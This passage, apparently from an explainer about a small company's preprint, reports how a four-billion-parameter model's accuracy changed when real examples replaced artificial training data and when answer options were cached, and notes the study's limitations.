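Rajput and colleagues then replaced some of the artificial training examples with real questions about privacy policies and tested the model on contracts. Accuracy fell from 87% to 78% on one set of questions and from 96% to 80% on another. The drop may have come from misleading real examples or from the loss of the artificial ones they replaced, but the experiment cannot show which.

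All these results come from one model with four billion parameters, in a preprint from a small company that tested its own product. The tests included only a few dozen real multiple-choice questions. A larger or differently trained model might keep more of its ability to follow rules when its options are cached. The company has published the individual predictions, so others can at least recalculate the results.

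Caching the options would save little time in a bounded emergency decision, because the list of permitted actions is usually short. With five options, the cached version was only 6 ms faster than joint scoring. It was also less accurate on rule-dependent choices before the special training, at 54% compared with 100% for joint scoring. Caching saves much more time with long lists, such as the 77 message topics.
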